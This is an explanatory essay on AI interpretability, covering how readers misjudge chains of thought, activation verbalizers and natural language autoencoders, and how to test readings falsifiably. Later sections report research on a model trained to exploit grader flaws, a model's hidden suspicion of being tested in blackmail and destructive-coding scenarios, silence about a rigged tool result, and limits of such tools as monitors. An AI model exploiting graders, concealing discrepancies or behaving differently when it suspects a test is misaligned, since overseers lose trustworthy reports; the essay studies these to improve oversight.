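| Sheep in three cities | Charleston has 4 × 20 | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | Seattle has 20 | A plan to find Charleston's number first |
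| Students in a dance class | 16 divided by 4 is 4 | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same sentence | "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." |

Most people got the dance class question right, but even there the deletion only replaced one way of calculating a quarter of 16 with another. In the sheep question, the sentence most people chose appears again just before the target, so the model could do without the first copy. The glasses question is a more serious case. Without "Okay, let's see" at the very beginning, the model went straight to the total instead of stopping to check it. Readers would be unlikely to guess that, and on a harder problem a missed check could lead to a wrong answer.

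If the test mostly measures phrasing, the 29 percent result shows that people are bad at predicting how a model's text will continue. It wouldn't show that they misunderstand the argument. Someone who says that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 might still be right. But the result would be evidence against a common kind of claim about these texts, such as that the model checked the price of the glasses because the discount looked suspicious.

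A better test would measure the effect on the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this by having a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point in the text. The importance of a step $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the original answer before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the chance rose from 0.52 to 0.94, so the importance of that step was 0.42.

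Du and colleagues say that the two steps look equally important in the text, but a careful reader might notice that the second is more specific, and the wording does seem to carry some information. Capable language models identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the accuracy that the measurement noise would have allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. The result suggests that the mismatch isn't only about phrasing, but these readers were language models, so we still don't know how people would do.

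The school problems may also have made the narrative test unusually hard, because a reader can't identify the step that produced an answer if the model would have given that answer anyway. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a chain of thought, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. On the collection of school problems that Levy and colleagues used, a small Google model followed the error to a wrong answer only 3.9 percent of the time and usually carried on as if the error weren't there. On harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error 40.9 percent of the time. Du and colleagues likewise found fewer important steps on easier problems, where the answer was often already likely before the reasoning began.

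People might therefore do better with harder problems, where the answer depends more on the text. Levy and colleagues expect their result to hold in other domains, but they tested only this one. The closest evidence comes from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of annotators separately marked how each step in a chain of thought seemed to follow from earlier ones, and agreed closely. For competition mathematics, Lee and colleagues compared such links with a causal measure of how much hiding one step from the model changes the probabilities of the words in a later step. The measure was not significantly better at predicting the links than choosing the nearest steps.

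So readers can agree about the structure of a difficult argument while the model depends on its sentences in a different pattern. But this measure also concerns wording, so it shares the main weakness of the narrative test. Better presentation is unlikely to fix the mismatch between readers and the model. In Felder and Miller's *ReTrace* (2025), interactive diagrams helped people understand a model's reasoning more accurately than the raw text did, but a diagram of the links people see in a text won't show which ones the model depends on.

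### How text can help a model without explaining it

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The notes are essential, but they needn't record every calculation, and they only have to make sense to the person who wrote them.

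Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to get 42. But the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 doesn't explain how the program got 42, because it leaves out the rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The written list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but would mislead anyone who took it literally.

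I think the first half of the example also holds for chains of thought, since no text records everything that a model computes between one word and the next. The second half shows only that a private code is possible. When Hao and colleagues inserted a sentence about avoiding Einstein, the models usually avoided Einstein, so the sentence worked roughly as an English reader would expect. The effect of "Okay, let's see" in the problem about the glasses is more likely to have little to do with its meaning. Models may well use only some sentences in the ordinary way, and readers would then need to know which ones.

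### Predicting answers from explanations

Most people read a model's reasoning to learn how the model will behave, not to find out which sentence influenced which. An explanation could help with that even if they misunderstand the process. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 student volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either a chain of thought or a justification written after the answer.

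One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, and its explanation mentioned shape and weight, but also that an Oscar is an award and that the game would damage it. In the altered question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The explanation didn't make clear which of its reasons was enough on its own, so the reader had to decide whether the answer would change.

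With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice. Even so, the explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

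The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the altered question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail made volunteers abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models that made the same kind of predictions appeared to benefit far more. But they could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. The table shows the percentages for one typical combination, in which GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its chain of thought.

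| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 76.8 | 91.9 |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0 | 80.9 |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 86.0 | 88.1 |

The explanation raises GPT-4.1's overall score by 15 points, but much of that gain comes from attempting more questions. If each question it declined were scored as a coin toss, it would get about 77.6 percent without the explanation and 85.0 percent with it, a smaller but still useful gain of about 7 points.

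Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a stronger case for explanations. They had 18 models answer questions about subjects such as heart disease and income, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answers to similar questions about real cases that differed in one or two features. To score the explanations, they divided the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain:

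$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent, for example, the score would be 0.10/0.30, or 33 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so each model's explanations improved accuracy.

To test whether this help came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, with the GPT-5 models going from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack, but a model with no access to the first one's computation still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

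So an explanation can improve readers' predictions even when they misjudge the model's process. An explanation of James's sprints might be that the total is the number of sprints times the number of sessions times the length of a sprint. From this, a reader could correctly predict that the model will answer 400 for four 50-metre sprints twice a week. The prediction would be just as accurate if another model had written the explanation, or if the reader wrongly believed that sentence B had influenced the target.

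Good predictions on average can also hide the cases a reviewer most needs to catch. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Random variation causes some reversals like this, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A reviewer checking for gender bias would have found nothing suspicious in the explanation.

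## Does the problem disappear when an AI system does the interpreting?

People misjudge which parts of a model's own reasoning text mattered. Another approach is to have a second AI system, rather than a person, examine the model's internal activity and describe it in words. But the second system can fill gaps with what it has learned about the world, as a person does when guessing what a red patch on an X-ray means.

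### Labels for neurons

Researchers have long tried to label the parts of neural networks, such as neurons. A neuron is a single number that rises or falls with the input. To label one, researchers run a large collection of text through the network, pull out the sentences that produce the highest values, and look for something they have in common. If the top sentences all concern court cases, the label might be "legal language". People used to write these labels, but language models now often do.

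In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often had an obvious theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal activity and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of sentences people could write.

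Suppose a neuron responds to lists of any kind. In a collection of recipes, the sentences that activate it most would be lists of ingredients, and the label would probably be "food". In court records, they would be lists of charges, and the label would be "crime". A language model would make this mistake as easily as a person, because both see only those sentences. Heap and colleagues also found that a language model's labels can score well on networks with random weights.

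Even an accurate label describes what activates a part of the network, not what that part does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied a small, old language model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". A sparse autoencoder found features that responded strongly to one particular name. With fifteen of them switched off at once, the model still completed 98 percent of the test sentences correctly, and the most selective features tended to have the least influence on the answer. This is a small study of one model, but it shows how a correct label such as "active on Mary" can mislead someone who wants to know how the model chose that name.

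### From activations to sentences

A label summarises a neuron's behaviour over many inputs, but a reviewer usually wants to know what a model was doing with one input. Researchers try to find this out with a *verbalizer*, a second language model. They give a text to the model under study, called the *target model*, and copy its activation, the long list of numbers it holds at one layer for one word. They insert this list into the verbalizer's prompt, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and ask a question about it. The verbalizer's reply is the explanation.

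The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target. One method, Patchscopes, uses the copy unchanged. Another, LIT, first trains the copy to answer questions about activations, using questions that researchers already know the answers to.

A verbalizer is useful only if it reports more than the target's input, which anyone can read without it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call this additional content privileged information, meaning facts about the target that are accessible only from its internal states.

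Li and colleagues began with a test earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. The target is given text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as the currency. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer, the baseline and LIT each got 64 percent right across six kinds of question, while Patchscopes got 38 percent. With the model Ministral, the baseline got 68 percent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27.

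The verbalizers must have used the activations, since nothing else they were given identified the subject. But they may have used them only to recover the input. To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A language model that answered from the reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. A verbalizer could therefore extract "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own training. The answer would be right as long as both models had learned the same facts.

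### When the two models know different things

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then gave the verbalizer the target's activations and asked it about the people.

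The experiment used three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes matched what someone might guess from the name. In the second, the attributes were shuffled among the people, so a person with a Japanese-sounding name might come from Brazil. In the third, both the names and the attributes were made-up words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method gave the right country for Llama 3.

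| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT scored 72 percent with the original facts but only 3 percent with the shuffled ones. The target model had learned the shuffled facts, but the verbalizer's answers from its activations fitted the original list better. Those answers were what one would guess from the name. With the made-up words, every method scored zero on all six attributes.

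The zeros are hard to interpret because the target, though it could state the facts when asked, may not have retrieved them while reading a name in an unrelated question. In a similar set-up with more people and fewer possible answers, a simple probe trained on the activations identified only 18 to 38 percent of the attributes. The activations may therefore have contained little for a verbalizer to report.

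The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on facts about the made-up people. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target had learned none of these facts. LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even those had to use words that only the verbalizer had learned.

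When a verbalizer extracts a name and fills in the facts it associates with that name, it does something close to belief projection, as when a person who sees a barn expects the classifier to have answered "barn". A reader is worse off with the verbalizer, because people know what their own assumptions are likely to be but may not know the verbalizer's.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training a verbalizer on questions also requires researchers to know the right answers, and for the most interesting questions about a model they don't. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that doesn't need those answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short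 paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

Training minimises the reconstruction loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

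This formula doesn't require the text to be readable. When the researchers began with plain copies of the target, the verbalizer produced nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving. So they first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus saw a piece of text, but no activations, and had to imagine what a language model reading that text "must be 'thinking about'". The summaries were short paragraphs with headings, and the finished NLAs still write that way.

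This initial training alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, roughly half the final figure. So a good part of an NLA's score comes from imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner studied this in July 2026, according to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the usual way and started another on implausible explanations. The two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7 percent of the second's. The standard NLA had started at 21 percent, so its claims became less plausible during training. The content of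 an explanation seems to depend heavily on the examples the verbalizer first learned from, and the reconstruction score barely changes with them.

### Why good reconstruction allows false sentences

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "French" whenever the activation indicated Russian, and "Russian" whenever it indicated French. The reconstructor would learn to swap the words back, so the score would be as good as before, but anyone who read the text would get the language wrong every time.

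Denamganaï turns this into a general proof. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ any rule that exchanges texts for other texts without merging two of them. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The two pairs produce identical reconstructions from different texts, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the words mean the same thing to a reader as they do to the reconstructor.

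The released NLAs don't seem to use a code this extreme. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so the reconstructor must be relying largely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

False details can still be useful to the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but each indicates that the text is giving someone's real name, and "Gellell" and "Ellzell" even resemble the right spelling. A wrong name can therefore bring the reconstructed activation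 closer to the original, which is what the training rewards.

### False details, mostly correct themes

NLAs confabulate, much as Xuan and colleagues' participants did when an explanation lacked the answer they wanted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by checking NLAs' claims about the input against the input. Broad claims, such as that a text concerned historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. In one case, the NLA named a real Joseon chronicle that the text never mentioned.

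Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed about the same with further training, although it should have fallen because true claims helped more. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three openly available models, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults both rose as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the input contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of claims.

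That range probably makes the explanations look worse than they are. A correct statement about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported, because the input wouldn't contain it. An explanation can also evidently be useful as a whole even when most of its sentences are wrong. A language model that read only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

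These checks cover only claims about the input, so they can't show whether claims about the model's plans or suspicions are more accurate. People want an NLA for this second kind of claim.

### Editing an explanation to change the model

One way to test a claim about a model's plans is to change the claim and see whether the model changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then steered the model as follows:

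1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They gave the original and the edited text to the reconstructor, which produced an activation for each.
3. They added the difference between these activations to the model's real activation at the end of the line.

About half the time, the steering made the model end its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". So the words in the explanation do correspond to something in the activation that the model uses. The result is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might work whatever the model had planned. Earlier research found such planning in an older Claude model by a different method, which makes the claim more believable.

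A second experiment used an edit that didn't contain the answer. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's explanations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. This produced more odd answers than adding a random change did, which is better evidence that the explanation reflected something that influenced the model's answer. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

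### Audits with outside evidence

NLAs have been most convincing where they suggested an idea that researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, and once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This finding would hold even if the explanations were full of false details.

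Anthropic also tested whether auditors could uncover a motive that researchers had planted in a model. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, then taught it to exploit those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent without the NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

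Li and colleagues' question about the source of the knowledge applies here too. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. When an explanation named the fictional study, the name may have come from those weights and not from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the original model had learned the same information, but it does matter to anyone who wants to claim that the model was thinking of the study when it added the chocolate.

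Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model has an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found such signs 16 percent of the time, although the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known set of coding problems and below 1 percent in real conversations.

Nobody can observe what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect its suspicions. When they rewrote the test prompts to look more like real requests, signs of suspicion in the explanations became less frequent or stayed the same. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, the signs became more or less frequent accordingly. These results support comparisons between conditions, but the 26 percent figure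 doesn't measure how often the model suspected a test, because the researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled explanations suggested a test. Sampling more explanations would probably have raised the figure.

An explanation can also mention tests because the conversation is about tests. The researchers flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

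### True accounts and close rivals

Someone reading an NLA's explanation must be able to reject a false account of the model, even one that is nearly right. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short, true descriptions and then up to eight false versions of each, changing one or two details. Another language model read the NLA's explanation and chose the description that the explanation supported.

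Some of the false versions were recognisable without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the test with explanations from the wrong conversations. The score is the share of the remaining distance to perfection that the right explanation covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with the right explanation} - \text{score with a wrong one}}{1 - \text{score with a wrong one}}$$

For Qwen, the gain was (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 12 percent, and for Gemma it was about 25 percent. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was above 90 percent. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. They conveyed the subject but not the details that separate a true account from a similar false one, which agrees with the finding that themes are more reliable than specifics.

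A reader could find those details in the conversation, so a second experiment tested something a reader can't determine from the conversation alone. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts looked alike in both cases, but running the model without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer.

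A simple probe could use the activation just before the answer to partly distinguish the two kinds of case. Given one case of each kind, it would rank them correctly 72 or 73 percent of the time for Qwen, depending on the set of questions, and 76 or 87 percent for Gemma. Yet none of the more than 1,000 explanations at that position mentioned the hint. They described the question and the fact that an answer was due. Explanations at other words might have mentioned the hint, but Denamganaï didn't test them. Someone who relied on the explanations tested would have had no reason to suspect that a hint had made a difference, even after checking each sentence for truth.

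### Reducing and detecting confabulation

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction loss, which can fail to reward correct information. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If a reconstructor has no explanation and guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the arrow points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down, which averages 2. If it is then given an explanation that correctly says the arrow is horizontal, guessing "right" gives an error of 0 or 4, which also averages 2, so the explanation earns no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

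Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the blur. If the blurred arrow could be pointing right or up, the word "horizontal" shows that it points right, so the training now rewards that word. The table shows the percentage of claims that the input did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
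|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as informative as the standard ones and had fewer writing faults. This is a clear improvement, but most of their claims still lack support.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model that turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and a separate model that answers questions from that text alone. In tests on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, verbalizers that answered questions directly invented the patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the new method. The new method's first model is never asked for a name, so it isn't prompted to supply one and can leave it out of its description.

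The method mostly avoided false names by giving no name. It got the name right in only 3 percent of cases, and it identified the patient's sex no more often than a model with no information. The verbalizers that invented nearly every name got the sex right at least 99 percent of the time. Still, for most purposes it is better to leave out a detail than to invent one, because the reader can see that something is missing.

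Asking the verbalizer how sure it is doesn't help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested verbalizers on models that had learned to keep a word secret. One verbalizer gave a right answer and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", and reported 100 percent confidence in both. When Torrielli and colleagues sampled each answer twenty times, the replies agreed 75 percent of the time for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

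Repetition is therefore a useful sign, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found for neighbouring words. But checking for repetition can expose only guesses that vary between attempts, not a prejudice that stays the same. In the shuffled biographies, a verbalizer that associates a Japanese-sounding name with Japan could give that answer all twenty times.

Despite these problems, Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 and another model, Claude Mythos Preview, before deployment. But Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Even if NLAs needed little compute, they would be poor monitors on their own, because the explanations in the hint experiment left out the one thing a monitor would have been looking for.

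### What the human reader adds

Anthropic advises people to read NLA explanations for their themes, not for single claims, and to confirm what they find by other methods. This is good advice, but someone has to decide what the theme is. The explanation for the couplet mentioned a rabbit several times, but it also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer that was not in the input. A reader accepts the rabbit as a theme and dismisses the jacket, partly because the rabbit recurs and partly because it fits a rhyme about a carrot. The second reason comes from the reader's own expectations, which would also make a false claim about a rabbit hard to notice.

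The wording also makes it easy to infer more than the text supports. In a simulated scenario where Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, an explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The verbalizer generated those words, although they read like a thought the model had. At most, the sentence is evidence that the activation contained something related to artificial scenarios. A reader who concludes that the model refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test is adding a causal claim that the sentence doesn't make.

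The interpretability gap therefore remains, but in a different place. With a heat map, the reader has to guess what the model detected in the red patch. An NLA describes what the model detected, though the description may be false, and the reader has to guess whether the model used it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to make such a judgment when they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception at the word where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier words. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features inside the model influence its output, indicated that the model had worked out 491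 before it called the tool and then relied mainly on that result. The researchers' reading is probably correct, but it came from comparing several explanations and using a second method. Someone already worried about deception could have quoted only the explanations that mentioned it.

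## How can a reviewer test whether a reading is about the model?

When Opus 4.6 kept quiet about the rigged calculation tool, researchers checked their reading of its explanations with a second method. Reviewers can do the same with any explanation if they treat what they conclude from it as a hypothesis. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at the explanation, write down what you expect it to show and what you would conclude from that.
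2. After looking, list the other readings that fit it equally well.
3. Find a change to the input or the model for which these readings predict different results.
4. Make the change and see which prediction holds.
5. Repeat this on cases that you did not choose yourself.

In the first step, reviewers learn how much of their reading came from their own assumptions. A radiologist who expected red over the cloudy area and then sees it there has more reason to look for rival readings. A developer can help with the second step by stating which questions the explanation cannot be used to answer.

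Psychologists adopted a similar habit, called preregistration, after many published findings turned out to be false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents preregistration and corrections for running many tests as examples for research on explaining AI to follow.

### A tube in the red patch

Suppose a model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and the red patch on the heat map covers an opacity (a cloudy area), a medical tube and a faint scanner artefact. Before seeing the map, a radiologist is 80 percent sure that the model uses the opacity, and gives the tube and the artefact 10 percent each. The map would look the same in all three cases, so seeing it should not change these probabilities.

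The radiologist then erases the tube with editing software and runs the model again. If the model uses the tube, its prediction will change with a probability of 0.9. If it uses something else, the probability is 0.05, since the erasing might leave a smudge that affects the model. The prediction changes, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tube} \mid \text{change}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.09}{0.135} \approx 0.67$$

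| What the model uses | Belief before | Chance of a change | Belief if the prediction changes | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Tube | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Scanner artefact | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The last column shows what the test leaves open. If the prediction had stayed the same, the radiologist could have ruled out the tube but not the artefact, because erasing the tube doesn't distinguish the artefact from the opacity. That would take another test, such as erasing the opacity.

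The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, the assumed chance that the edit would change the prediction even if the model didn't use the tube. That chance could be higher, because an edited image may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and nobody knows in advance how the model will respond to it. If the chance were 0.5, the probability that the model uses the tube would rise only to 0.09/0.54, or about 0.17. The radiologist can estimate the chance by repainting a strip of lung of the same shape next to the tube and counting how often that changes the prediction.

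A second X-ray with the same result would raise the belief in the tube from 0.67 to 0.97, but only if the two results are independent. If the software leaves the same kind of smudge every time, the second result adds little.

The example also assumes that the model uses only one of the three. A real model might use both the opacity and the tube, and if either is enough for it to answer "pneumonia", erasing only the tube will not change the answer. A reviewer can check for this by erasing them separately and then together.

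The number of edits the radiologist tries also matters. If each edit has a 5 percent chance of changing the prediction by accident, a radiologist who erases ten irrelevant objects from different images has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that seems to matter ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). The radiologist can reduce this risk by writing down the suspected object beforehand and confirming the result on new X-rays.

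### Claims that a test could refute

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that too much work on explaining neural networks produces attractive pictures but no falsifiable claims. They warn that looking through such pictures can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see their own concerns in an inkblot. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

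They illustrate the remedy by improving one hypothesis in stages, from very weak to strong. Their example concerns neurons that respond to a single feature, but the stages work equally well for the X-ray:

| Strength | Claim |
|---|---|
| Very weak | The model looks at the lungs in a sensible way. |
| Weak | If the model uses the opacity, the map will be red there. |
| Average | Erasing the opacity will lower the predicted probability of pneumonia. |
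| Strong | Erasing the opacity will lower the probability more than erasing the tube will, especially when the opacity is large. If the model uses the tube, erasing the tube will lower it more. |

Nothing could refute the first claim, because "sensible" can mean almost anything. The second claim could turn out false, but a red patch doesn't support it over its rivals. The strong claim includes a rival and the result that would favour that rival.

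Leavitt and Morcos describe a test of this kind on a neuron that researchers had found to respond to whether a text was positive or negative. When others removed the neuron, the network labelled sentiment almost as well as before. This counts against the idea that the network needed that neuron to judge sentiment, although it may have used the neuron when it was there and relied on other neurons when it was gone.

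*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to newer methods that change something inside a model and observe the effect, as when researchers steered a model towards a different rhyme. It finds that these methods do better, but their claims are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. To use such a claim to fix a model, someone would have to identify a part that keeps the same role, predict what changing it will do, and say beforehand what would count as failure.

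### Chest drains

The tube example has a real counterpart. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this that were found without using an explanation. A radiologist reviewing a model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain and scored the two groups separately.

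The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure looked good because 80 percent of the pneumothoraces had drains, which meant those patients were already being treated. The model did worse on the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

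This comparison needs only the model's outputs and someone to label the images. The labelling can be cheap because it may not need experts. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) used non-experts to mark drains on another set of X-rays. The comparison's weakness is that images with drains may differ from those without in other ways. For example, doctors might insert drains mainly for large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

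*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes that explanation less likely. Models in that study were more confident of a pneumothorax when an image contained a drain, even if the patient had no pneumothorax. This would be expected if the models were relying on the drain, but some of these patients may have recently had a pneumothorax, and the models could be detecting what remains of it.

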